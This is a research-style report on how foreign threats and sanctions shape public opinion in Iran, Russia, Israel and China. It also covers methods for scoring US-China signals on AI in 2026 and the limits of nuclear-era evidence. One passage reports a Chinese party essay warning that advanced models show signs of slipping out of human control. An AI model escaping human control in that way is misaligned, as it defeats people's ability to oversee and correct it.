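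An ordinary poll can only compare people who already knew about sanctions with people who did not, and those groups differ in many other ways. A survey experiment solves this problem by randomly choosing who hears about the pressure. The researcher asks everyone the same question, but first shows a random half of them a sentence about, say, foreign sanctions. Patriots, viewers of state television and people who lost their jobs end up in both halves in roughly equal numbers, and so do people with traits the researcher never thought to measure. Suppose 2,000 people take part, and 60 per cent of those who saw the sentence oppose nuclear inspections, compared with 52 per cent of those who did not. The estimated effect is 8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 12.

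But reading a sentence about sanctions differs from living under them. The experiment may understate the effect of real pressure because many respondents already know about that pressure, or overstate it because they read the sentence with full attention and hear no opposing arguments.

### Sacred values in Iran

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) ran an experiment on threats against a nuclear program, reported in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*. They recruited 1,418 Iranians online and asked how they felt about Iran ending its work on nuclear energy. Fourteen per cent (193 people) said Iran should not end this work, however great the benefits. The researchers classed this group as holding a sacred value, one that people refuse to trade for material gain.

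Everyone then considered an imaginary deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programs and hand their facilities to the United Nations. Respondents were randomly assigned to read only this, or to read also that Iran would receive $40 billion or that the UN would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. The reward and the threat had similar effects, so the researchers combined the two groups. Among people with a sacred value, adding either one lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians. The other respondents reacted about the same to every version.

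The backfire was modest. Converting the test statistics, assuming groups of equal size, gives a drop in approval of about 0.3 standard deviations and a rise in expected anger of about 0.4. The drop in approval is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. A two-sided test gives a probability of about 8 per cent that chance alone would produce a difference this large, above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Because the researchers combined rewards with threats, the result is weak evidence about threats alone.

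A second experiment, with 579 people, replaced nuclear energy with nuclear weapons and found no backfire. The researchers suggest that Iranians connect nuclear energy, more than weapons, with sovereignty and national respect. But only 75 people in this experiment held a sacred value, so the researchers would probably have missed an effect as large as the one for energy. Their direct tests also found no statistically significant difference between the two experiments.

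Researchers cannot randomly assign sacred values, so the cause of the backfire is also uncertain. People with sacred values were more religious, more nationalistic and closer to the regime, and any of these traits might explain their reaction. The sample was highly educated and 83 per cent male, and in the first experiment only 56 per cent of respondents lived in Iran.

### Russia and Israel

President Putin's approval ratings stayed very high after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and Western governments imposed sanctions. In *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, Frye (2019) tested whether the sanctions rallied support for the government, using two nationally representative surveys from November 2016 and January 2017. Reminding Russians of the sanctions did not raise support for their government, and some groups became less supportive. Respondents reacted more strongly to a reminder of the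 annexation, which was very popular. A researcher who compared Putin's ratings before and after the sanctions would therefore have mistaken the popularity of the annexation for a reaction to Western pressure.

Reminding people of sanctions lowered approval of the United States and the European Union, but only among Putin's supporters, according to a summary in The Moscow Times' *Crimea, Economic Sanctions and Rally Around the Flag in Russia* (2024). Reminding them of the economy's poor performance since 2014 sharply reduced support for the government among both Putin's supporters and his critics. In *Are sanctions pushing Russians to rally around the flag?*, Frye finds little evidence that sanctions made Russians either support their leaders or turn against them.

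The surveys could still have missed a rally. Russians had lived under sanctions for more than two years, so even the comparison group had already felt their effects. Putin's ratings also had little room to rise.

Grossman, Manekin and Margalit (2018), in *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries*, found a clearer backlash in Israel. The EU's 2015 decision to label goods produced in the West Bank increased both Israeli support for hardline policies and hostility towards Europe. In a survey experiment that varied the type of sanction and the country imposing it, Israelis were likely to support concessions only if a country they saw as a key strategic ally imposed a comprehensive boycott, a scenario the researchers consider very unlikely.

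This is consistent with Miller's finding that American nuclear sanctions deterred mainly countries that depended on the United States. It is also a reason to doubt that threats between rivals would persuade the public, since neither side fears losing the other's friendship.

### China under American pressure

Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three experiments during the trade war between the United States and China, each with about 3,000 Chinese internet users. They asked whether China should raise or lower its trade barriers, on a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning freer trade. Some respondents first read that the United States had increased its barriers.

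| When | Average without the reminder | Effect of the reminder | Share wanting higher barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019, during a truce | 6.6 | About −0.7 | Rose from 13 to 26 per cent |
| July–August 2019, after new American tariffs | About 4.5 | About −0.7 | Rose from 53 to 68 per cent |
| April–May 2021, under President Biden | 4.5 | −0.9 | Rose from 52 to 70 per cent |

Among respondents who did not see the reminder, the average fell by about two points between the first two surveys, as the United States raised tariffs and restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei. This drop was about three times the effect of the reminder, which suggests the experiments understated the effect of real pressure. Steinberg and Tan are cautious about the comparison because each survey reached different people.

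Only a small part of the shift came from a wish to retaliate against the United States, and many respondents became less supportive of trade with all countries. A threat from one rival could reduce public support for agreements with others, though these experiments did not ask about arms. In the second experiment, telling people that retaliatory tariffs would break World Trade Organization rules recovered about 0.4 of a point, so an existing agreement can soften the reaction.

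Trade barriers can punish a country without demanding anything, so Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020), in *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, studied explicit threats, using American pressure on China to change its currency policy. They considered whether a threat might affect public opinion by making defiance costly, arousing national pride, or giving people new information about who would gain from the change. In their experiment with Chinese internet users, the threat reduced support for changing the policy. The results favoured the third explanation, that the threat altered people's beliefs about who would win and lose.

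The same reasoning may apply to arms control. Few citizens have firm views on inspection rules or limits on computing power, so if a rival threatens force to obtain such measures, people may conclude that the measures favour the rival. A neutral government or their own scientists could propose the same measures without giving that impression.

Threats also affect what a government can say in reply. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two experiments about China's territorial disputes. Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened to use force. This is the audience cost Fearon described, found here in a country without competitive elections. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not carry out. A government that answers an ultimatum with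 angry but vague language may therefore still be able to compromise, while one that announces its own red line has made compromise harder.

In a study of 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found that broken commitments and empty threats both drew substantial disapproval because people worried about China's international reputation. If this extends to arms control, public opinion could help hold Beijing to limits it has signed.

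### Evidence on AI

In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* (2025), Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of either competition with the United States in AI or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies and more likely to see data as important to Chinese firms' success in AI. The effect was stronger among men and college-educated people, and the researchers think nationalism is the likely reason. They measured willingness to help the national AI effort, not opposition to limiting it.

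In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals randomly varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Across the seven countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than those that put innovation first. The 2,036 Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones.

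This experiment contained no threat, so it shows only what people prefer without one. A researcher could repeat it in China after telling a random half of respondents that American officials had discussed attacking Chinese data centres. If each person gave one yes-or-no answer about an international agreement, detecting a five-percentage-point drop in support would take about 1,570 people in each half.

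Ordinary polls suggest what such an experiment might find. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults conducted from October 2025 to January 2026. When asked how China should respond to American restrictions on chip exports, 40 per cent chose limiting rare earth exports, 35 per cent investing in China's own chip industry, 21 per cent getting around the restrictions through other countries, and 4 per cent negotiating. The poll had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the restrictions caused this attitude. In an earlier report, *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, Gueorguiev attributes Chinese pessimism about cooperation more to internal factors than to external pressure.

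### Polls and tweets from Iran

Evidence on military threats comes mainly from Iran, and none of these studies used random assignment. Asadzade (2025), in *External Threat and Nuclear Preferences*, compared Iranians' survey answers before and during the April 2024 clash with Israel. Strong support for nuclear weapons rose significantly. More respondents cited security and deterrence when explaining their views, while mentions of prestige, progress and national rights hardly changed. A survey conducted before and during a sudden event is better evidence than one spanning fifteen years, because less else can change in a few weeks.

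University of Maryland researchers have asked about the same subject since 2009. *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2025) reports telephone interviews with 1,000 Iranians in September and October 2025, a few months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran. The share who wanted both atomic bombs and nuclear power was 36 per cent in 2022, 41 per cent in March 2024, 47 per cent in October 2024 and 51 per cent after the 2025 war. The rise therefore began before the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, and sampling error could account for the last four-point increase.

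After the war, 56 per cent of respondents wanted Iran to expand its nuclear activities and 28 per cent wanted to restore them to their earlier level. When asked to choose what the war had shown, 72 per cent said that Iran must become much better armed, and 23 per cent said that it must cooperate more with world powers, even if this meant sharp limits on its nuclear and missile capabilities. Yet 70 per cent of respondents supported a regional group whose members would reject nuclear weapons and inspect one another, as did 56 per cent of those who wanted a bomb. Most also thought that temporary limits like those of the 2015 deal could be acceptable. Half wanted no talks until Iran was confident that the United States sought a mutually beneficial agreement, and another three in ten wanted credible assurances against further attack. This supports Pauly's view that a target needs assurance as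 well as a threat.

In Responsible Statecraft's *Trump's regime change fantasies never stood a chance*, the Maryland researchers combine fifteen polls of Iranians from 2014 to 2024. The share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 26.5 per cent before the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal to about 14 per cent afterwards. The withdrawal also broke a promise, so threats and sanctions may not explain the whole fall.

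Rezaeedaryakenari, Ghafouri and Kasap (2025), in *Who rallies round the flag?*, used machine learning to classify attitudes in nearly two million tweets by more than 1,000 Iranian influencers during Donald Trump's first presidency. Comprehensive sanctions generally improved attitudes towards the Iranian government, even among its moderate opponents. Sanctions on particular people or organisations had a milder effect that depended on the target. Iran blocks Twitter, so most Iranians never take part in these conversations, and influencers may post what their followers want to read.

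### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when the three reactions are separated.

| Reaction | Experiments | Polls and other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More support for the government | Frye found none in Russia. | Rezaeedaryakenari and colleagues found some among Iranian influencers. Farzanegan and Gholipour found far more confidence in Iran's army but little more in its civilian government. |
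| More hostility to the country applying pressure | Frye found it among Putin's supporters, and Steinberg and Tan found a wish to retaliate in China. | Grossman and colleagues found it in Israel, and the Maryland researchers found it in Iran. |
| Less support for what that country wants | Steinberg and Tan and Gueorguiev and colleagues found it in China, and Dehghani and colleagues found it in a minority of Iranians. | Gallagher and colleagues and Asadzade found rising Iranian support for nuclear weapons. |

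There is weak evidence that pressure makes a government more popular, but fairly consistent evidence that it hardens opinion against the rival and its demands. A leader can therefore gain no popularity from a threat and still find a deal harder to defend.

The severity of a sanction matters less than who imposes it. Comprehensive sanctions by an adversary produced the strongest rally among Iranian influencers, but an imagined comprehensive boycott by a close ally was the only measure likely to make Israelis favour concessions.

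Reactions also depend on prior loyalty to the government. In Russia, only Putin's supporters showed this resentment, and the Iranians who reacted against the proposed deal were closer to the regime than other Iranians. In the Iranian tweets, however, moderate opponents also moved towards the government.

People can blame their government for hardship without welcoming foreign pressure. In the Maryland poll, three in five Iranians thought domestic mismanagement and corruption did more harm to the economy than sanctions. But Iranians can like Americans, dislike their rulers and still oppose American coercion. In the combined polls, the minority with a favourable view of the United States was more likely than other Iranians to say that sanctions badly hurt ordinary people.

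Governments try to shape these reactions. Dehghani and colleagues note that an Iranian minister compared the sanctions to those that the Prophet Muhammad's opponents had imposed on him and his followers. Showing that such framing changes opinion is harder. Steinberg and Tan found similar reactions in all three Chinese surveys, although the amount and tone of state media coverage of trade differed greatly between them. People who followed the news more did not usually react more strongly to the reminder. The Chinese evidence suggests that the backlash does not depend on propaganda, although propaganda may strengthen it.

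### From survey answers to signed limits

People in authoritarian states may hide their opinions. To detect this, researchers sometimes give half the respondents a list of four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I trust the authorities". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.5, about half the respondents agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody has to say which statements they agree with.

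Gallagher and colleagues found slightly more trust in Iran's authorities when they asked directly than indirectly, which suggests that some people hid their distrust. They also asked whether Iranians in general are afraid to voice political opinions. Among the 22 per cent who said yes, only 6 per cent trusted the authorities, compared with about half of the whole sample. But 60 per cent of this group still wanted to rebuild or expand the nuclear program after the war. The 84 per cent figure for the full sample may therefore overstate support, but fear is unlikely to explain the whole majority.

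Random assignment does not remove the problem of respondents exaggerating their loyalty. If everyone exaggerates equally, the difference between the two groups is still correct. But a reminder of foreign pressure could make criticism feel disloyal, and the experiment would then record more caution as more support.

Most survey experiments measure opinions minutes after the treatment, so they cannot show how long an effect lasts. The Chinese trade surveys offer indirect evidence that real pressure can have longer effects. Among people who saw no reminder, support for open trade was about as low in spring 2021 as in summer 2019, although the pandemic and other events may have helped keep it low.

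In Iran, answers to a hypothetical question were close to public opinion after a real attack. In October 2024, 80 per cent of respondents said that Iran should rebuild or expand its nuclear program if the United States attacked it. After the attack, 84 per cent said it should. Iran and Israel had already exchanged strikes by October 2024, so an attack was not hard to imagine. Respondents who do not know what an AI data centre does may find an attack on one harder to picture.

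Even accurate measures of public opinion don't show what leaders will sign. Steinberg and Tan report that China's government asked for public comment on how to answer American tariffs in 2018 and then cited public support when it retaliated. Its leaders may have been following opinion, or using it to justify a decision they had already made. Iran's public preferred arms, but its government still signed the June 2026 memorandum, with its limits on enriched uranium, eight months after the Maryland interviews. The government's later refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites fits the public mood better, but officials had their own reasons to keep inspectors away.

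## Can news and official texts show whether rivals are becoming more hostile?

Researchers use news reports and official statements to track what governments do from week to week. They usually turn these sources into event data, which are records of who did what to whom and when. If Washington restricts chip sales to China on 16 November, the record lists the United States as the actor, a restriction as the action, China as the target, and the date. Each type of action has a score on a scale from hostile to cooperative, so researchers can add up the scores for one month and compare the total with the previous month's.

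### From news stories to scores

The best-known scores come from Joshua Goldstein, who in 1992 asked a panel of international relations specialists to rate types of event. His scale runs from −10 for a military attack to +8.3 for military aid. Later researchers adapted it to a longer list of event types called CAMEO, in which criticism scores −2, sanctions −8 and fighting −10. Adding these scores makes five critical speeches equal to a battle. A month with many friendly and hostile acts can also have the same total as a quiet month, so many researchers add up friendly and hostile acts separately.

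Software writes almost all the records. Three datasets cover the whole world:

| Dataset | Period | How it codes the news | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDELT | From 1979, updated every fifteen minutes | Software matches word patterns in a huge range of news outlets, many of them through machine translation. | It contains many duplicates and false events, and its volume grows with the number of news websites. |
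| ICEWS, built for the US Defense Department | 1995 to 2023 | Software matches patterns in a smaller, selected set of outlets. | It ended in 2023. |
| POLECAT, the successor to ICEWS | From 2018 | Language models trained on labelled examples read news in several languages. | Its event types differ from the older ones, so researchers cannot simply join the two series. |

GDELT's records are drawn from news stories, so they are not a reliable count of events. In 2014 the news site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to chart kidnappings in Nigeria, then acknowledged that it had counted news stories about kidnappings. In a 2016 *Science* paper, Wei Wang and colleagues checked protest records from GDELT and ICEWS by hand. Only about a fifth of the GDELT records they could check described a real protest, while the share for ICEWS was much higher.

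Large language models can now code texts from written instructions. In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli tested ChatGPT on tweets and news articles that trained annotators had already labelled. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate, on average, than paid crowd workers. Andrew Halterman and Katherine Keith ran a harder test, in which they gave smaller open models the coding rules from three political science projects. The models often failed to follow the rules until the researchers trained them further on examples. Today's models are much stronger than those in either test.

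Even an accurate coder has trouble with rare events, and threats are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 official statements contain a threat. A model that catches 90 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other statements will report 18 real threats and 49 false ones. It classifies nearly 95 per cent of the statements correctly, but only 27 per cent of those it flags contain threats. Errors can also differ between languages. If the American and Chinese governments make 20 threats each, and the model catches 90 per cent of those in English and 70 per cent of those in Chinese, the American government will look more aggressive. Researchers can estimate and correct such errors by having people check a random sample of the texts in each language and each period.

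### Reading official statements

Event data reduce a speech to one action, while text analysis keeps more of its content. The simplest form of text analysis uses a dictionary, a list of hostile and friendly words that a computer counts. Dictionaries handle diplomatic language badly. Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reported that on 16 November 2026 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a declaration on AI by the United States and nine other countries. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should join hands to develop it, without drawing ideological lines or forming closed and exclusive circles. A dictionary would count mostly friendly words in this reply, although it was a criticism.

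Word counts can also mistake fear of a technology for hostility toward a rival. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the problems of governing AI worldwide. It warned that advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control and might one day endanger humanity's survival. A dictionary-based measure would count "threat", "danger" and "loss of control" and score the essay as hostile. But the danger it describes comes from the technology, and a government that takes this danger seriously has more reason to accept limits.

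A topic model groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text draws on each group. It could show that Chinese officials talk more about AI safety than they did a year ago, but not whether their tone is friendlier. It also depends on stable vocabulary. In September 2026 the Trump administration began calling AI "super intelligence", so a topic model might split one subject into two, and a search for "artificial intelligence" would miss many American statements.

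A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, for example as threats, criticism or offers. It can learn that "exclusive circles" is a complaint, but it may also learn the habits of one spokesperson or period and fail when those change.

Chinese diplomatic warnings are useful here because their vocabulary is fairly regular. A spokesperson may express concern, then strong dissatisfaction, then report "solemn representations", meaning a formal protest to the other government. One of the strongest warnings is "don't say we didn't warn you", which the *People's Daily* printed before China's wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. The rank of the source also matters, because a formal government statement carries more weight than a spokesperson's answer to a question. Paul Godwin and Alice Miller traced these patterns in *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013). Mao's remark about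 exclusive circles ranks low in both wording and source.

The vocabulary can become a less reliable warning. In May 2019 the *People's Daily* used the same phrase about rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need. China did not cut off supplies that year, so a classifier trained on the two wars would have raised a false alarm.

### The American and Chinese record on AI in 2026

On 20 September 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI during trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue within those trade talks (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Later that week, during Xi's state visit, the two governments agreed on the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The agreement is the seventh of eight points in the Chinese list (CCTV News, *中美达成八点成果共识*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China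 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

The next session of the dialogue was due in November. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Five days later, a caption in Caixin's comment piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as planned for that month. A careful coder would therefore record the leaders' meeting as held and the separate session as scheduled, with no confirmed result.

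The main evidence on what the leaders agreed comes from each side's own account. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told journalists that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). In an NBC interview, he spoke of "minimum guardrails" but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by Xinhua reporters 杨 and 王 (2026), mentions none of these agreements.

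| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | The leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence". | China respects the American wording, but its own texts still say "artificial intelligence". |
| Next session of the dialogue (September) | By November | In November |
| AI rules (November) | The leaders agreed to write safety rules together. | Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for keeping AI under human control. |
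| Military AI (November) | The leaders agreed that AI should not launch major military action by itself. | No mention |

China's remark about respecting the American wording comes from a foreign ministry answer published in Yangcheng Pai's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). It is a polite way to neither confirm nor deny an agreement. The omission of military AI in November is harder to interpret. China may not have agreed, may regard the point as covered by "human control", or may have left it out of a short summary. Giving each document a single score can also mislead. The Chinese account, for example, combines Xi's offer to cooperate on AI with a warning about Taiwan.

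### Scoring the same events in different ways

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the two governments became more hostile over AI between September and November. She gives +3 to a new agreement that both governments confirm, +2 to talks that both confirm, +1 to a friendly official statement, −1 to criticism, −4 to a new restriction and −6 to a government's threat of force. Anything not aimed at the other country scores zero, and so does an agreement that only one side reports.

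| Date | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | A former American official calls for considering strikes on Chinese data centres. | 0 |
| 20 September | He and Bessent discuss AI. | +2 |
| 23–25 September | The governments agree on the dialogue and the incident channel. | +3 |
| 28 September | China's foreign ministry says it is willing to keep talking through the dialogue. | +1 |
| **September total** | | **+6** |
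| 10 November | Bessent speaks in favour of the dialogue. | +1 |
| 12 November | A *China Daily* editorial accuses Washington of urging cooperation while restricting exports. | −1 |
| 16 November | The United States announces tighter limits on sales of AI chips to China. | −4 |
| 16 November | Mao Ning criticises exclusive circles. | −1 |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen. | +2 |
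| 19–20 November | Trump and Bessent report agreements that the Chinese account does not mention. | 0 |
| November | *Qiushi* publishes its essay. | 0 |
| **November total** | | **−3** |

Under this scheme the relationship cooled, mostly because of the chip restriction. Someone who thought the restriction mattered less could score it −1, which would make the November total zero. The other choices in the scheme affect the result as much.

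The story about military AI shows how one remark can look like many events. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reprinted the Reuters story on Bessent's single interview, and The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) rewrote it. CGKhabar's Hindi version, *अमेरिका-चीन में सैन्य AI पर बड़ा समझौता* (2026), calls the outcome a big agreement in its headline. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, added "No Autonomous Strikes" to the headline. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, repeated the claim eight days after the interview and noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

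| Coding decision | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme above | +6 | −3 |
| Accept the American account of one agreement in Shenzhen | +6 | 0 |
| Count each of the six reports of Bessent's claim as a new agreement | +6 | +15 |
| Treat the tighter ban on Chinese companies that Udinmwen mentions as a second restriction | +6 | −7 |
| Treat the former official's call for strikes as a government threat | 0 | −3 |

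The same three months can therefore show a sharp cooling, a slight one or a large improvement. Averaging the scored events instead of adding them reduces the effect of duplicates. The November average with all six reports counted is +1.4, still below September's +2.0. A real dataset would also duplicate the September agreement and the chip restriction, so its total would partly measure how widely editors repeated each story.

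Removing duplicate reports of an event takes judgement. A common filter keeps one event of each type per pair of countries per day. It would count Bessent's November speech twice, because the time difference between New York and Asia led some reports to date it to the 10th and others to the 11th. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) is about the same speech, but a program that read only the headline would record the September agreement a second time, in November.

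The first two rows both describe the evidence correctly, so a researcher can't choose between them on accuracy alone. If she is studying agreed limits, she should require confirmation from both governments, since a limit that one party does not acknowledge is hard to enforce. If she is studying how Washington wants the relationship to look, she should accept the American account. Either way, she needs to choose the rule before she sees the totals.

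### Do threats come before cooler signals?

With a longer series, researchers can test whether threats tend to precede a change in tone. Let *S*ₜ be the score of Chinese signals in week *t*, and *T*ₜ the number of American threats that week. A lagged regression estimates

*S*ₜ = *a* + *φS*ₜ₋₁ + *βT*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ,

where *a* is a constant, *φ* measures how much of one week's tone carries over to the next, *β* is the effect of last week's threats, and *e*ₜ is everything else. If *β* is −2 and *φ* is 0.5, one threat lowers the score by 2 in the following week, by 1 in the week after, and by 4 in total. Economists call this a test of Granger causality, after Clive Granger. The name is misleading, because the test shows only that past threats help to predict the tone.

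Governments plan ahead, so the order of events can mislead about cause. The United States announced its chip restriction on 16 November, and three days later the leaders met and spoke warmly. A regression on daily data would show a hostile act followed by friendlier signals, as if pressure had worked. But the two governments had agreed in September to meet in Shenzhen, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so the meeting would probably have gone ahead without the restriction. Washington may have tightened the rules beforehand to gain leverage, or because it expected China to tolerate them so close to a summit.

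The timing in September is also hard to interpret. A former official called for considering strikes, and within weeks the two governments agreed on a dialogue. But China's foreign ministry had already said on 24 July that it was willing to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI (Beijing News, *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识*, 2026). There was also alarm about AI in September. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety risks and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown. Such alarm could lead some Americans to call for strikes and both governments to talk.

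A confounder of this kind can produce a convincing false result. Suppose alarming news about AI comes in 10 weeks out of 50. Somebody makes a threat in 60 per cent of those weeks and in 10 per cent of the other 40. Friendly talks follow half the alarming weeks and a tenth of the calm ones, whether or not anyone has made a threat. On average there will be ten weeks with threats, six of them alarming, and talks will follow 34 per cent of the ten. Talks will follow only 14 per cent of the weeks without threats. The threats appear to raise the chance of talks by 20 percentage points, although they have no effect.

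Researchers can reduce these problems by adding alarming AI news and the calendar of planned meetings to the regression. They can also add next week's threats as a check. Future threats cannot cause this week's tone, so if they seem to predict it, something else must explain the link, such as a shared cause or a government that expected the threat. Passing this check does not rule out a shared cause that affects threats first and tone a week later.

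Small samples limit how weak a relationship these methods can detect. September to November 2026 covers only 13 weeks, so a simple correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant. A weekly record starting with the first American and Chinese government talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, would have about 130 entries by the end of November 2026. Most of those would be zero, so the longer series would help less than its length suggests.

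## How far does nuclear-era evidence apply to rivalry over AI?

The record of American and Chinese signals over AI is still too short to show whether threats help arms control, so researchers have to rely on evidence from the nuclear era. Whether that evidence applies to AI is a question of external validity, meaning how far a finding holds for other actors, times or technologies.

Researchers can judge whether a nuclear-era finding applies to AI rivalry by listing the conditions that made it true and checking whether each one holds in the new setting. Nicholas Miller found that the threat of American sanctions deterred nuclear programs in countries that depended on the United States. His finding also depends on Washington being able to discover a program before it produced a bomb. China buys some American technology, but it has no American protection to lose, and its AI program is already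 under way.

The average effect of threats across past cases can be correct and still mislead about a particular rivalry. Suppose threats raise the chance of agreed limits by 30 percentage points when the target is much weaker and lower it by 10 points when the two sides are equal. If nine-tenths of the cases in a study involve weak targets, the average effect is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 10, or 26 points. An adviser who applied that figure to two equal powers would recommend a threat that makes agreement less likely. Researchers can estimate the effect for equal powers separately only if they have enough such pairs, and the nuclear record contains very few.

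### Where the two settings differ

Most nuclear evidence concerns a strong state pressing a weaker one, as when the United States pressed Libya and Iraq. The United States and China are close to equal in AI, and both have nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not make it safe to invade a state with well-protected nuclear forces. Such a state can also respond to threats against something it values highly by raising the risk of nuclear war. If he is right, Libya's concessions are weak evidence of what would make Beijing or Washington yield.

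Nuclear programs are also easier to measure than AI programs. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked alike from outside, although the 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Experts have no comparable measurement of what an AI system can do. Outside observers can see large data centres but not the algorithms running inside them.

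Governments built the first nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. A threat against a government affects those companies only if the government can control them. In the same volume, Mueller notes that the US government has limited influence over its AI industry, and that Chinese leaders may doubt the US government could control AGI built by an American company. Private development could also help a rival, because companies that compete for customers and investors tend to announce their breakthroughs.

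AI changes faster than diplomacy usually moves. NATO offered talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1979, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eight years later. If negotiations over AI took that long, their definitions would probably no longer describe the technology.

The effects of an attack are harder to predict. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But a trained model is a set of files, so a developer with copies elsewhere would still have the model after losing the machines, much as Iraq still had its scientists after losing its reactor in 1981.

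A government whose AI project is attacked may not know who did it. Nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but Mueller warns that hackers or agents might sabotage them without revealing which government sent them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who is responsible. That is plausible for deterrence, but it doesn't extend to bargaining, because a government can't offer concessions to a saboteur it can't identify, and it may mistake the damage for an accident.

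Finally, the target may have more to lose by yielding. Libya gave up a program that had never produced a weapon. A government that stopped frontier AI research alone would lose expected economic growth and might fear lasting subordination to a rival that continued. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel as Japan's leaders did in 1941, when desperation drove them to a disastrous war. Each side would lose less under a mutual limit, because its rival would stop too. The closest nuclear precedents for such a limit are agreements between the superpowers, and most cases in which threats disarmed a weaker state offer no guidance.

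### The trade-off between transparency and security

A threat can produce a verified agreement only if the two sides can agree on how to verify it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that they often cannot. One side needs enough transparency to catch cheating, while the inspected state needs to be sure that inspectors counting its weapons won't also learn how to attack it. If catching cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely give, the two sides will not reach a deal, even if both would be better off with one.

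Their model shows how much monitoring a deal needs. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and *τ* the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The attempt costs *k*. Success is worth *G* more to the cheat than being caught and punished, and the deal creates a total benefit of *S*. If we ignore the lower value that governments place on later gains, a deal can deter cheating when

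[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the benefit that a cheater would lose, multiplied by the chance that the rival finds out. The right side is the expected net gain from cheating. If *S* = 10, *G* = 20 and *k* = 1, a technology with *λ* = 0.1 needs no monitoring, because it takes so long to build that cheating brings no net gain. If *λ* = 0.5, the rival must detect 80 per cent of unfinished attempts. An AI project that could improve itself quickly would have a high *λ* and, if it brought dominance, a very high *G*.

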